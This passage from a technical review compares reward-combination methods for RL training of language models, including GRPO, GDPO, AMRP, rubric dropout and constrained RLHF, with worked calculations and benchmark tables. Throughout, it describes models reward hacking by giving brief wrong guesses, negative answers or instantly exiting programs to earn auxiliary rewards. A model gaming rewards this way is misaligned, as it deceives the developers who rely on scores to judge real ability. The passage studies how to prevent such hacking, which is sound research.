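| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.41 | +2.15 |
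| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.15 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 | −2.15 |

GRPO gives B and C the same advantage. Normalising each reward separately gives them different advantages, but the higher one goes to C, the wrong answer. B is the only one of the four responses with bad formatting, which lowers its advantage by 1.73, more than the 1 it gains for being correct.

Another of Liu and colleagues' examples does not work as they describe. Three responses each earn exactly one of two rewards, with the first two earning one reward and the third earning the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and so does GDPO, although the paper states that GDPO would give non-zero values. The first reward standardises to 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 and the second to −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, so each response's total is zero. Li and colleagues prove that this always happens when every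 response earns exactly one of two binary rewards and the weights are equal. So if a group consists only of long correct answers and short wrong ones, separate normalisation does not favour the correct ones.

### What GDPO achieved

The tool-calling results are the best replicated, with each figure averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call external software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for format. On a standard tool-calling benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its format was correct in 80.7% and 76.3% of cases respectively. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, rising from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in format. With Dr.GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model reached only 29.3% accuracy and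 never learned the format.

In mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps. The differences were largest on AIME:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
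| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO for all three models but left each of them below its starting accuracy. Much shorter reasoning may explain some of that loss, but it is hard to tell how much without a model trained on correctness alone. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and level in one. It had fewer overlong responses in all fifteen, so its gain on the auxiliary reward was more consistent than its gain in accuracy.

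The training curves for the 1.5B model also show the length reward reaching its maximum within about 100 steps under both GDPO and GRPO, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered under both methods, but it recovered further under GDPO and kept improving, whereas under GRPO it began to decline again.

For programming, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with rewards for the share of tests passed, length and running without errors. The length reward depended on passing every test, so these runs combine normalisation with a second defence. With all three rewards, pass rates under GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.7 percentage points on each of the four benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile. On CodeContests, for example, 15.8% of responses were too long under GDPO, compared with 19.3% under GRPO, and 2.5% of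 programs had such errors, compared with 3.9%. With only the test and length rewards, pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher under GDPO than under GRPO.

### Rare successes count for more

Standardising a 0-or-1 reward makes each success worth more when successes are rare. If $K$ of $n$ responses earn the reward, each of them receives

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}}$$

In a group of eight, a lone success is worth 2.65, while each of six successes is worth 0.58. This helps when correctness is the rare reward, because training then gets more out of the few correct answers. The trouble starts once the model solves most problems and the rare event is a short answer. Consider eight responses, scored for correctness and brevity:

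| Responses | Correct | Brief | GRPO advantage | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six long correct solutions | 1 | 0 | +0.38 each | +0.20 each |
| One short wrong guess | 0 | 1 | +0.38 | +0.91 |
| One long wrong attempt | 0 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.11 |

GRPO pushes the model equally hard towards the guess and each correct solution, whereas normalising each reward separately pushes it more than four times as hard towards the guess as towards each correct solution.

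Whether the guess gains overall depends on compatibility, because brevity is only rare if real attempts are seldom brief. Li and colleagues worked this out numerically in their two-channel model, since their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO. Suppose that almost every response is a real attempt, that the primary success rate $\rho$ is 0.9, and that compatibility $\eta$ is 0.1. Then 91% of the attempts are correct and 10% are brief. A guess is correct only 10% of the time but always brief, so in a very large group its average advantage is

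$$\frac{0.10 - 0.91}{\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.09}} + \frac{1 - 0.10}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}} \approx -2.83 + 3.00 = +0.17$$

and guessing spreads. With a compatibility of 0.2, the two terms are −2.65 and +2.00, and guessing dies out. The threshold in between is about 0.11 for very large groups and 0.18 for groups of eight.

It rises quickly as the task gets harder. For groups of eight, it is 0.087 at a primary success rate of 0.95, 0.30 at 0.85 and 0.49 at 0.8. Guessing spread at every compatibility Li and colleagues checked, up to 0.6, when the success rate was 0.75 or less.

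Below the threshold, MO-GRPO can be worse than GRPO on the plain sum of rewards. At $\eta = 0.1$, guessing became dominant after about 7,200 updates with MO-GRPO, compared with about 10,200 with GRPO from the same starting point. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on where training begins. At $\eta = 0.2$, a model that started with 45% real attempts and 5% guesses kept making real attempts under MO-GRPO but ended up guessing under GRPO. A model that started with 50% real attempts and 20% guesses ended up guessing under MO-GRPO too.

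Most of Li and colleagues' language-model runs ended in guessing or its equivalent. The table gives pass@4 at the end of training, with their additive rule for comparison.

| Auxiliary reward | 1.7B, additive | 1.7B, MO-GRPO | 4B, additive | 4B, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 0.138 | 0.151 | 0.220 | 0.217 |
| Negative answer | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Fast program | 0.096 | 0.148 | 0.350 | 0.372 |
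| Program that exits at once | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.108 | 0.123 |

With the brevity reward, both models trained with MO-GRPO wrote responses averaging nine tokens, as they did under the additive rule. With the speed reward, MO-GRPO did slightly better, but both models still scored lower than before training. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with the brevity reward, it ended up only guessing answers under MO-GRPO but kept solving problems under the additive rule.

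These results fit the model. When the Qwen models trained on correctness alone, only 4% of the 1.7B model's responses and 12% of the 4B model's were both correct and brief, so compatibility was low. Both models also failed far too often for the threshold to be low. Every reward was 0 or 1, so there was little of the scale imbalance that MO-GRPO was designed to correct. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, and their version of MO-GRPO has no batch normalisation. Batch normalisation can make training more stable, but it probably would not have reversed the outcome, because it leaves the comparison between responses unchanged.

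### Why normalisation helped in another experiment

Yuan and colleagues got a much better result when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GDPO, using fixed, equal weights for accuracy, format and length.

| | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MATH | 86.4% | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy, AMC | 55.3% | 33.8% | 53.0% |
| Accuracy, AIME | 26.0% | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| Average accuracy | 55.9% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
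| Average format score | 25.6% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

GDPO recovered most of the accuracy that GRPO had lost and kept most of the improvement in format. Accuracy was still lower than the untrained model's, so if accuracy is the true reward, GDPO reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. A developer whose software cannot parse badly formatted answers might reasonably prefer the GDPO model to the untrained one.

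The main difference from Li and colleagues' setting is probably the length reward. Li and colleagues set the length limit below that of a typical solution. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, a correct solution could usually earn the length reward too, so the model could learn from a rare correct answer without giving up the other rewards. For example, a group of eight might contain three responses that hit the token limit and earn nothing, four short wrong answers that earn the format and length rewards, and one correct response that earns all three. GRPO reinforces the correct response 2.6 times as strongly as each short wrong answer. With separate normalisation, the ratio is 3.6.

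The wrong answers in that group are still reinforced, because they score higher than the responses that hit the length limit. This happens most on hard problems, where real attempts are long and often fail. GDPO lost the most accuracy there, dropping 6.0 points on AIME, compared with 1.8 on MATH and 2.3 on AMC.

Separate normalisation may not fully explain the recovery. In these single runs, PPO on the plain sum of the rewards ended slightly more accurate than GDPO, though its format score was only 53.5%.

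### Overlapping rewards and near ties

Standardising the rewards equalises their spread but does not correct for overlap between them. If two of three rewards always agree and the third is unrelated to both, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives each matching reward a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the third a correlation of 0.45, because the property the matching rewards share is counted twice. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics runs, the three rewards had equal weights, but a response cut off at the token limit usually lost both the format and the length reward, so finishing on time counted about twice as much as being right.

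Developers already use GDPO where such overlap seems likely. *APE* (2026), which trains a system to improve prompts for image generators, switches from GRPO to GDPO when a vision-language model scores each image on several criteria. Scores that one grader gives to the same image will often rise and fall together. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) also uses GDPO, to train a search agent on several rewards.

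Normalisation can also amplify noise in learned rewards, because their scores are rarely exactly equal. Suppose a reward model gives four responses scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. The last response receives a standardised value of 1.73, exactly what it would get if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the difference of 0.01 is noise, it affects the update as much as a real difference of 1 would. In a plain sum, larger differences on other channels would have outweighed it. A channel has no influence on a group when all its scores there are identical, so a tiny difference can take it from no influence to full influence. In Ichihara and colleagues' simulation, normalisation helped because the noisy reward had by far the largest spread, but it amplifies noise when the noise is small and the real differences are smaller still.

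## Can better weights prevent reward hacking?

Separate normalisation gives every reward the same influence, but most developers care more about a correct answer than a short one. Giving correctness more weight usually only delayed the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, partly because GRPO can cancel out a small weight. Weights that change during training did better in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, but their method raises the weight of whichever reward lags behind, which may be faulty or almost impossible to earn.

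### How GRPO cancels a small weight

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, so a long correct answer earns 0.9 and a short wrong guess earns 0.1. One group of eight responses contains one long correct answer, one short wrong guess and six long wrong attempts. A second group of eight contains one short wrong guess and seven long wrong attempts.

| Response | GRPO, equal weights | GRPO, 0.9 and 0.1 | Dr.GRPO, 0.9 and 0.1 |
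|---|---|---|---|
| First group: correct answer | +1.73 | +2.63 | +0.78 |
| First group: guess | +1.73 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Second group: guess | +2.65 | +2.65 | +0.09 |

In the first group the weights work as intended, and training no longer reinforces the guess. In the second group, where the rewards are 0.1 and seven zeros, they make no difference under GRPO. Reducing the weight reduces the guess's lead over the mean, but it also reduces the standard deviation by the same factor, so the guess gets the same advantage as it would with a reward of 1. Dr.GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller weight does give the guess a smaller advantage.

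### How small the weight has to be

Li and colleagues calculated safe weights in their three-action model, in which the policy chooses between doing nothing, guessing ($a_1$) and making a real attempt ($a_2$). With weights $w_P$ and $w_A$ on the primary and auxiliary rewards, the expected training rewards are

$$a_1:\; \eta(w_P + w_A) + (1-\eta)\,w_A \qquad\qquad a_2:\; \eta(w_P + w_A) + (1-\eta)\,\rho\, w_P$$

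so a real attempt has the higher expected reward whenever $w_A/w_P < \rho$. In this model Dr.GRPO always ends up with the action that has the higher expected reward, so $\rho$ is its threshold from any starting point.

Developers would prefer a real attempt under the same condition if their true reward used the same weights. So if they know how much they value each property and set the weights to match, Dr.GRPO settles on the behaviour they want, at least in the model. Li and colleagues ran Dr.GRPO on language models only with equal weights, so their experiments don't test it with weights chosen this way.

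GRPO's thresholds are less regular. The table gives the largest safe ratio of auxiliary to primary weight for groups of eight, when no response can earn both rewards. It covers two starting policies. The first makes real attempts 85% of the time and guesses 5%, and the second makes real attempts 10% of the time and guesses 60%.

| Primary success rate $\rho$ | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting mostly with attempts | GRPO, starting mostly with guesses |
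|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

On easy tasks, GRPO works with almost any weight below that of correctness. A guess among seven correct answers gets an advantage of −2.65 even if its reward is only slightly lower, because standardisation magnifies the gap. On hard tasks, the same magnification favours the guess. When 10% of responses are real attempts and 30% of those succeed, 78% of groups contain no correct answer, and in those groups reducing the weight has no effect. Li and colleagues tried ratios down to 0.001 in this case, and guessing still prevailed over real attempts. At a success rate of 20% or below, it prevailed even from the more favourable starting point.

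The primary weight needed still depends on difficulty when some responses can earn both rewards. With a compatibility of 0.1 and a policy that started at 45% attempts and 5% guesses, the primary weight had to be about 1.1 times the auxiliary weight at a success rate of 0.9, but 3.9 times at a success rate of 0.3. With some weights, the policy settled on a mixture, such as 74% guesses and 26% real attempts at a success rate of 0.7 and a weight ratio of 0.9.

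A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, and the same weight applies to all of them. Under Dr.GRPO, the ratio must stay below the success rate on the hardest prompt, which may leave the auxiliary reward too weak to matter on the easy ones. Under GRPO, no positive weight is safe if the set includes even a few very hard prompts. This argument treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit of guessing could spread from hard prompts to easy ones, or a habit of careful work could spread from easy prompts to hard ones, so only training runs can show how much the hard prompts matter.

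### Fixed weights in training runs

Li and colleagues trained their two smaller Qwen models with GRPO on $0.9R_P + 0.1R_A$. The weights protected correctness in one of four cases. With the reward for negative answers, the 4B model kept a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with correctness alone. With the same reward, the 1.7B model's pass@4 fell to 0.040, and 99.9% of its final answers were negative. With the brevity reward, pass@4 fell to 0.202 for the 1.7B model and 0.213 for the 4B model.

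Before training, 4.8% of the 4B model's single responses were correct, compared with 6.8% for the 1.7B model, so the 4B model did not start with an easier task. But it learns more from correctness alone, reaching 50.3% against 31.0%. Groups without a correct answer may therefore have become rare before negative answers could spread.

With the negative-answer reward, every run of the 1.7B model at auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% when the model was trained for correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed this outcome, so a developer who stopped the run with the smallest weight early enough might have judged it a success.

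Yuan and colleagues found a similar result in their milder setting. When they gave accuracy twice the weight of either format or length, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 45.9% accuracy in mathematics, which is better than the 37.5% it reached with equal weights but well below the 55.9% it had before training.

### Weights that follow the scores

Since the right weight depends on how well the model is doing, several methods adjust the weights during training. *DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Dynamic Reward Balancing Optimization. An earlier version, *Mitigating Short Board Effect via Dynamic Reward Balancing in Multi-reward LLM Optimization*, describes the basic idea, which is to measure performance on each reward, shift weight towards the weaker ones, and continue training. Yuan and colleagues compare two DRBO rules, one that raises the weight of rewards with low scores and one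 that raises the weight of rewards that have recently improved most. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) offers further methods, some based on the gradients of the separate rewards, and reports more efficient training across several algorithms and models. Weights learned as Lagrange multipliers also change during training, but in response to a limit that the developer sets for each reward.

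Yuan and colleagues' own method is Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). For each reward $i$ it keeps a moving average of the mean score, $\mu_i$, and of the variance between responses, whose square root is $\sigma_i$. It also records $\Delta_i$, the latest change in $\mu_i$. From these it computes three terms, for shortfall, volatility and progress:

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)\big) \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon} \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

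Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the $\mu_i$ over all $K$ rewards, and $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, which is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The constants $k_s$, $k_p$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly each term reacts, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The weight is the product of the three terms, scaled so that the weights average 1:

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

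A reward gains weight if its score is below the average of the others, if its scores vary widely across responses relative to their mean, or if it has stopped improving.

The weights can become very unequal. Suppose accuracy averages 0.10, format and length average 0.95 each, and none of them is changing. With the constants that Yuan and colleagues use in mathematics ($k_s = k_p = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$), accuracy has a shortfall term of 2.89 and a volatility term of 4.0, while format and length each have a shortfall term of 0.22 and a volatility term of 1.2. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.87, and format and length get 0.07 each. A correct answer with neither auxiliary reward earns 2.87, and a wrong answer with both earns 0.13.

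For a reward that is always 0 or 1, the volatility term is a second measure of shortfall. It is calculated from the spread between responses, not fluctuation over time, and the ratio of that spread to the mean depends only on the share $p$ of responses that earn the reward, with $\sigma/\mu = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This ratio falls from 3 when 10% of responses succeed to 0.23 when 95% do.

AMRP cannot stop GRPO from cancelling small weights. If half of a group are wrong answers with perfect format and length and the other half earn nothing, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the weights are. AMRP probably helps by acting in groups that still contain correct answers. Early in training, many correct answers are badly formatted, and with equal weights they often tie with short, well-formatted guesses. AMRP breaks that tie in favour of the correct answer, which keeps correct answers common enough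 that few groups are entirely wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, the shortcut became much rarer than with equal weights.

### What adaptive weights achieved

The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct in mathematics, trained with GRPO on accuracy, format and length, are:

| Weights | MATH | AMC | AIME | Average accuracy | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 86.4% | 55.3% | 26.0% | 55.9% | 25.6% |
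| Fixed, equal | 72.0% | 33.8% | 6.8% | 37.5% | 94.4% |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 78.0% | 47.3% | 5.3% | 43.5% | 97.0% |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 81.6% | 53.9% | 17.9% | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| AMRP | 86.6% | 63.6% | 32.0% | 60.7% | 70.2% |

AMRP is the only method in the table whose accuracy ended above the untrained model's, but this came with lower format and length scores than the other methods had. Without a run trained on accuracy alone, it is hard to say how much the auxiliary rewards still reduced accuracy.

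AMRP improved accuracy less when the fixed weights did less damage. With GDPO, it raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2%, and with PPO from 54.3% to 57.8%. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, which had improved even under equal weights, it raised accuracy from 15.9% to 18.6%.

The size of the gain with GRPO is also less certain than the table suggests. Yuan and colleagues tried eleven other settings for AMRP's constants and how often it updates the weights. Average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 59.1%, with a mean of 57.4%, so the main result of 60.7% comes from the best of twelve settings. All eleven others beat both DRBO rules, but two scored slightly below the untrained model.

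This spread makes the ablations hard to interpret. Removing the shortfall, volatility or progress term lowered average accuracy to 57.0%, 56.3% and 57.1% respectively, and adding the three terms instead of multiplying them gave 57.6%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that every term contributes. But all four figures are within the range produced by changing the constants, and most of the differences come from AIME, which has only 30 distinct problems. The evaluation uses 32 copies of each problem, but the model always picks its most likely next token, so the copies should give nearly identical answers. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the AIME losses in the ablations amount to between two and four problems.

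The progress term in particular can have only a small effect. Its moving average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so a batch that scores 0.1 above the average changes the term by less than 4%. Removing the term would be unlikely to lower accuracy by 3.6 points, and chance may explain much of that drop.

In question answering with citations, AMRP improved both rewards compared with equal weights. The scores below average the two datasets, ASQA and ELI5.

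| Weights | Qwen3-4B, correctness | Qwen3-4B, citations | Llama-3.1-8B, correctness | Llama-3.1-8B, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.1 | 48.4 | 33.7 | 46.8 |
| Fixed, equal | 38.4 | 63.7 | 37.4 | 81.0 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 40.0 | 75.2 | 53.1 | 79.1 |
| DRBO, favouring recent improvement | 42.8 | 46.9 | 42.4 | 53.3 |
| AMRP | 43.7 | 74.6 | 65.7 | 85.4 |

Much of Llama's gain comes from ELI5, where its correctness score was 65.3 with AMRP and 14.8 with equal weights. Such a large jump is somewhat suspect. The test set has 200 questions, and the same automatic check produced both the training reward and the correctness score, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy the check.

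AMRP's gains were small in open-ended conversation. The three learned scores tend to rise together there, and the weights matter little when one kind of response does well on every reward. AMRP raised the average of the three scores from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Developers can also build a preference into AMRP by multiplying each reward's priority by a fixed factor. Favouring accuracy two to one this way gave an average accuracy of 60.2%, no better than AMRP without the preference. Using the same ratio only for the starting weights gave an average accuracy of 57.4%.

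### When the lagging reward is the faulty one

AMRP treats a low score as a sign that training has neglected a reward. But a score can also stay low because the reward is faulty, or because few good responses could ever earn it. For example, few right answers can earn Li and colleagues' reward for negative answers. Before training, 6.8% of the 1.7B model's responses were correct and 0.7% gave a negative answer. With the same constants as before and no recent change in either score, AMRP would weight negative answers at 1.51 and correctness at 0.49. The useless reward would start with about three times the weight of the useful one, although equal weights already led to collapse in this setting.

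Once negative answers became common, AMRP would shift the weight back to correctness. That might fix the run, but by then most groups could lack a correct answer, and changing the weight on correctness would not affect those groups. Yuan and colleagues did not test a faulty reward, and they note that AMRP does not check whether the rewards are valid.

A reward that no response can earn should do less harm under GRPO. It would get a large weight, but it would be constant within every group, so it would not affect the advantages. The other weights would shrink, but GRPO's normalisation cancels changes in their overall scale. A bad reward that a few responses happen to earn is more dangerous, because AMRP then magnifies the difference between those few and the rest.

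### Removing criteria at random

Training can keep changing the weights at random instead of searching for the right ones. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for rubrics, in which each criterion acts as a reward channel. At every training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from the reward. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

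Random removal favours no criterion on average. If it removes a share $f$ of the criteria, a response's expected lead over its group is multiplied by $1-f$, before standardisation restores the scale. Removal also adds noise, which is greatest for responses whose lead depends on a single criterion. A stock opening that satisfies only "well organised" gets no extra reward when that criterion is missing, while a response that is better in many ways usually keeps its lead. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

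The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and scientific questions. A cheap judge supplied the reward, and a stronger judge from another company graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. On the scientific questions, the 8B model's score from the stronger judge peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. With dropout, which removed half of the criteria at each step, it fell by 16.4 points. Dropout also raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600, from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. When dropout removed 60% of the criteria, the medical score ended half a point below that of the run without dropout.

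Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5 in science, so stopping it there would have given a better result than 400 more steps with dropout. Stopping at the peak requires a judge good enough to detect it, and in this experiment the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the one used for training.

Random removal works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria describe the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a block. The stronger judge gave higher scores with this approach than with independent removal, in both subjects and at every model size.

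One study compared dropout with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ most. In medicine, POW3R did worse than leaving the weights unchanged. The stronger judge's average score was 27.0 with POW3R and 28.2 with unchanged weights. This may be because responses differ most on the criteria that the model is just learning to exploit. The comparison used a single run with POW3R's default settings, but it shows that adaptive weights can speed up hacking.

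Random removal does not work well with only a few rewards. Li and colleagues adapted it to their two-reward setting by dropping the auxiliary reward from half of the groups. With the negative-answer reward, the 4B model kept 48.8% accuracy, close to the 50.3% it reached with correctness alone, but the 1.7B model fell to 2.8%. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also preserved accuracy in the 4B model but not in the 1.7B model. With the brevity reward, accuracy fell in both models, to 16.6% for the 1.7B model and 20.3% for the 4B model.

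Training on correctness, brevity and negative answers together led both models to give short, negative answers 100% of the time. Accuracy was 1.6% for the 1.7B model and 1.8% for the 4B model, the same as with the plain sum. A short, negative guess still earns reward as long as either the brevity or the negativity reward remains. These tests fall outside the method's intended use, since Yang and colleagues always keep at least three criteria and would have removed nothing from a list of two or three.

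### Aiming for the best achievable combinations

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train text-to-image models with PG-OT, a method that replaces the weighted sum of rewards with a set of targets for each prompt. They argue that prompts differ in the highest scores a good image can reach, so pushing every prompt towards one global target encourages the model to exploit the reward models. PG-OT generates several images for a prompt and finds the Pareto front, the images for which no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Training then moves the remaining images' scores towards the front using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points while moving them as little as possible overall. In human evaluations, PG-OT won nearly 80% of comparisons.

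However, a Pareto front gives no priority to correctness. If no response in a group earns both rewards, a long correct answer and a short wrong guess both lie on the front, and if no response is correct, only the guess does. Li and colleagues tested a simplified version that scores each response by its distance from the front, and it collapsed in all four cases with the smaller Qwen models. With the brevity reward, pass@4 was 0.151 for the 1.7B model and 0.203 for the 4B model, and with the negative-answer reward it was 0.032 and 0.040. Their version left out a safeguard from the original method, which uses a vision-language model to check for early signs of collapse, remove the reward model responsible and return training to an earlier checkpoint. That safeguard might have caught the reward for negative answers, but developers want to keep brevity.

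## Can limits on individual rewards prevent reward hacking?

A developer who doesn't know how much brevity is worth compared with a correct answer may still know that accuracy must not fall below 70%. Constrained training adjusts the rewards' weights during training to meet limits like this. In its inventors' experiments, it mostly did better than fixed weights. But the limits have to be on the right rewards and at roughly the right levels. Li and colleagues found that, on Qwen models, requiring a minimum rate of brief answers protected correctness no better than simply adding the rewards together.

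### How a limit becomes a weight

Suppose the developer wants to maximise one reward, whose average under a policy $\pi$ is $J_0(\pi)$, while keeping the average of every other reward, $J_i(\pi)$, at or above a threshold $\theta_i$. The usual method combines the objective and the limits in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_0(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

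Each $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the weight on reward $i$. Training changes the model to raise $L$ and changes the multipliers to lower it:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,(\theta_i - J_i)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. A multiplier rises while the model violates its limit and falls, at most to zero, while the model satisfies it. The thresholds are constants, so they don't affect how responses compare. The model still trains on a weighted sum, $r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$, but the limits now determine the weights.

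Suppose brevity is the objective and at least 70% of answers must be correct. Both rewards are 0 or 1, the multiplier on correctness starts at 0.8, and the step size is 1, which is far larger than developers would use.

| | Correct in the batch | Multiplier | Reward for a long correct answer | Reward for a short wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| First update | 40% | 0.8 + (0.7 − 0.4) = 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
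| Second update | 90% | 1.1 + (0.7 − 0.9) = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

At the start, a short guess earns more than a long solution. The first update makes the long solution earn more, and the second makes the short guess earn more again. Accuracy can therefore swing above and below the limit instead of settling there. The limit also applies only to average accuracy, so a model could meet it by solving 70% of the problems and guessing on the rest.

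### Stopping a reward before it misleads

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used limits on individual rewards to prevent overoptimisation. To their knowledge, this was the first study of overoptimisation with several combined rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's line matched the one a person had written. The other used a classifier to check whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question.

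Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other automatic metrics, three for textual quality and three for diversity, as a stand-in for the true reward. They chose these metrics because pushing either training reward too far would lower them. The experiment can therefore show whether limits prevent overoptimisation, but not how common overoptimisation is or whether people would prefer the resulting text.

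"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" defines a reward's proxy point as the level at which it stops being useful. The researchers first trained models on each of two rewards alone, an intent score and a METEOR score, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the data from all these runs to predict the evaluation score from the two rewards together. The surface peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the peaks found separately. Because the rewards are correlated, training on one also changes the other, so the peak found for one depends on the other's value at the time. The joint peak was only a prediction, since no single run had reached it.

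Moskovitz and colleagues used the joint proxy point as the limit in three constrained methods:

| Method | Objective | Limit on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | At least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | Exactly its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum | At most its proxy point |

For ξ-PPO, the multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots.

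μ-PPO and ξ-PPO both scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did less well, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation. The comparison with fixed weights was reasonably fair, because they used ten runs to tune those weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. When they tripled the length of training, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO.

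### Limits that are hard to find

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off at a lower value, and raising them by 10% brought overoptimisation back. The joint proxy point also worked better than the two separate ones. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding such thresholds requires at least some access to the true reward, for example by pausing training to ask human raters.

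Moskovitz and colleagues greatly reduced the total computation with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run. Each time the model reaches a new pair of thresholds, the search measures the evaluation score and uses it to choose the next pair. This performed well, although one of the searches settled on a local maximum. The model could not reach some proposed pairs, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, so they started the search near the original model's scores and limited each pair to an eighth of the run. They caution that the range of achievable pairs was small in this experiment, so the search may have started close to a good one.

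The proxy point may also move as the model changes. Two models can have the same average METEOR score, one because it writes well and the other because it has learned phrases that score well. A proxy point measured on one training path may therefore be too high or too low on another. Changing the reward model also requires a new measurement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses constrained PPO as a baseline with a single learned reward model. It describes finding the proxy point again by training PPO against the new reward and plotting the scores of a gold reward model.

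Even with good thresholds, the multipliers can react too slowly. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the multipliers could stay high for too long after the model had met a limit, so they used little or no momentum in the updates to reduce this. They also used smooth functions to keep the multipliers within bounds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* found that the smooth function used for exact limits also slowed the multipliers, and replaced it with a cutoff at −1 and 1.

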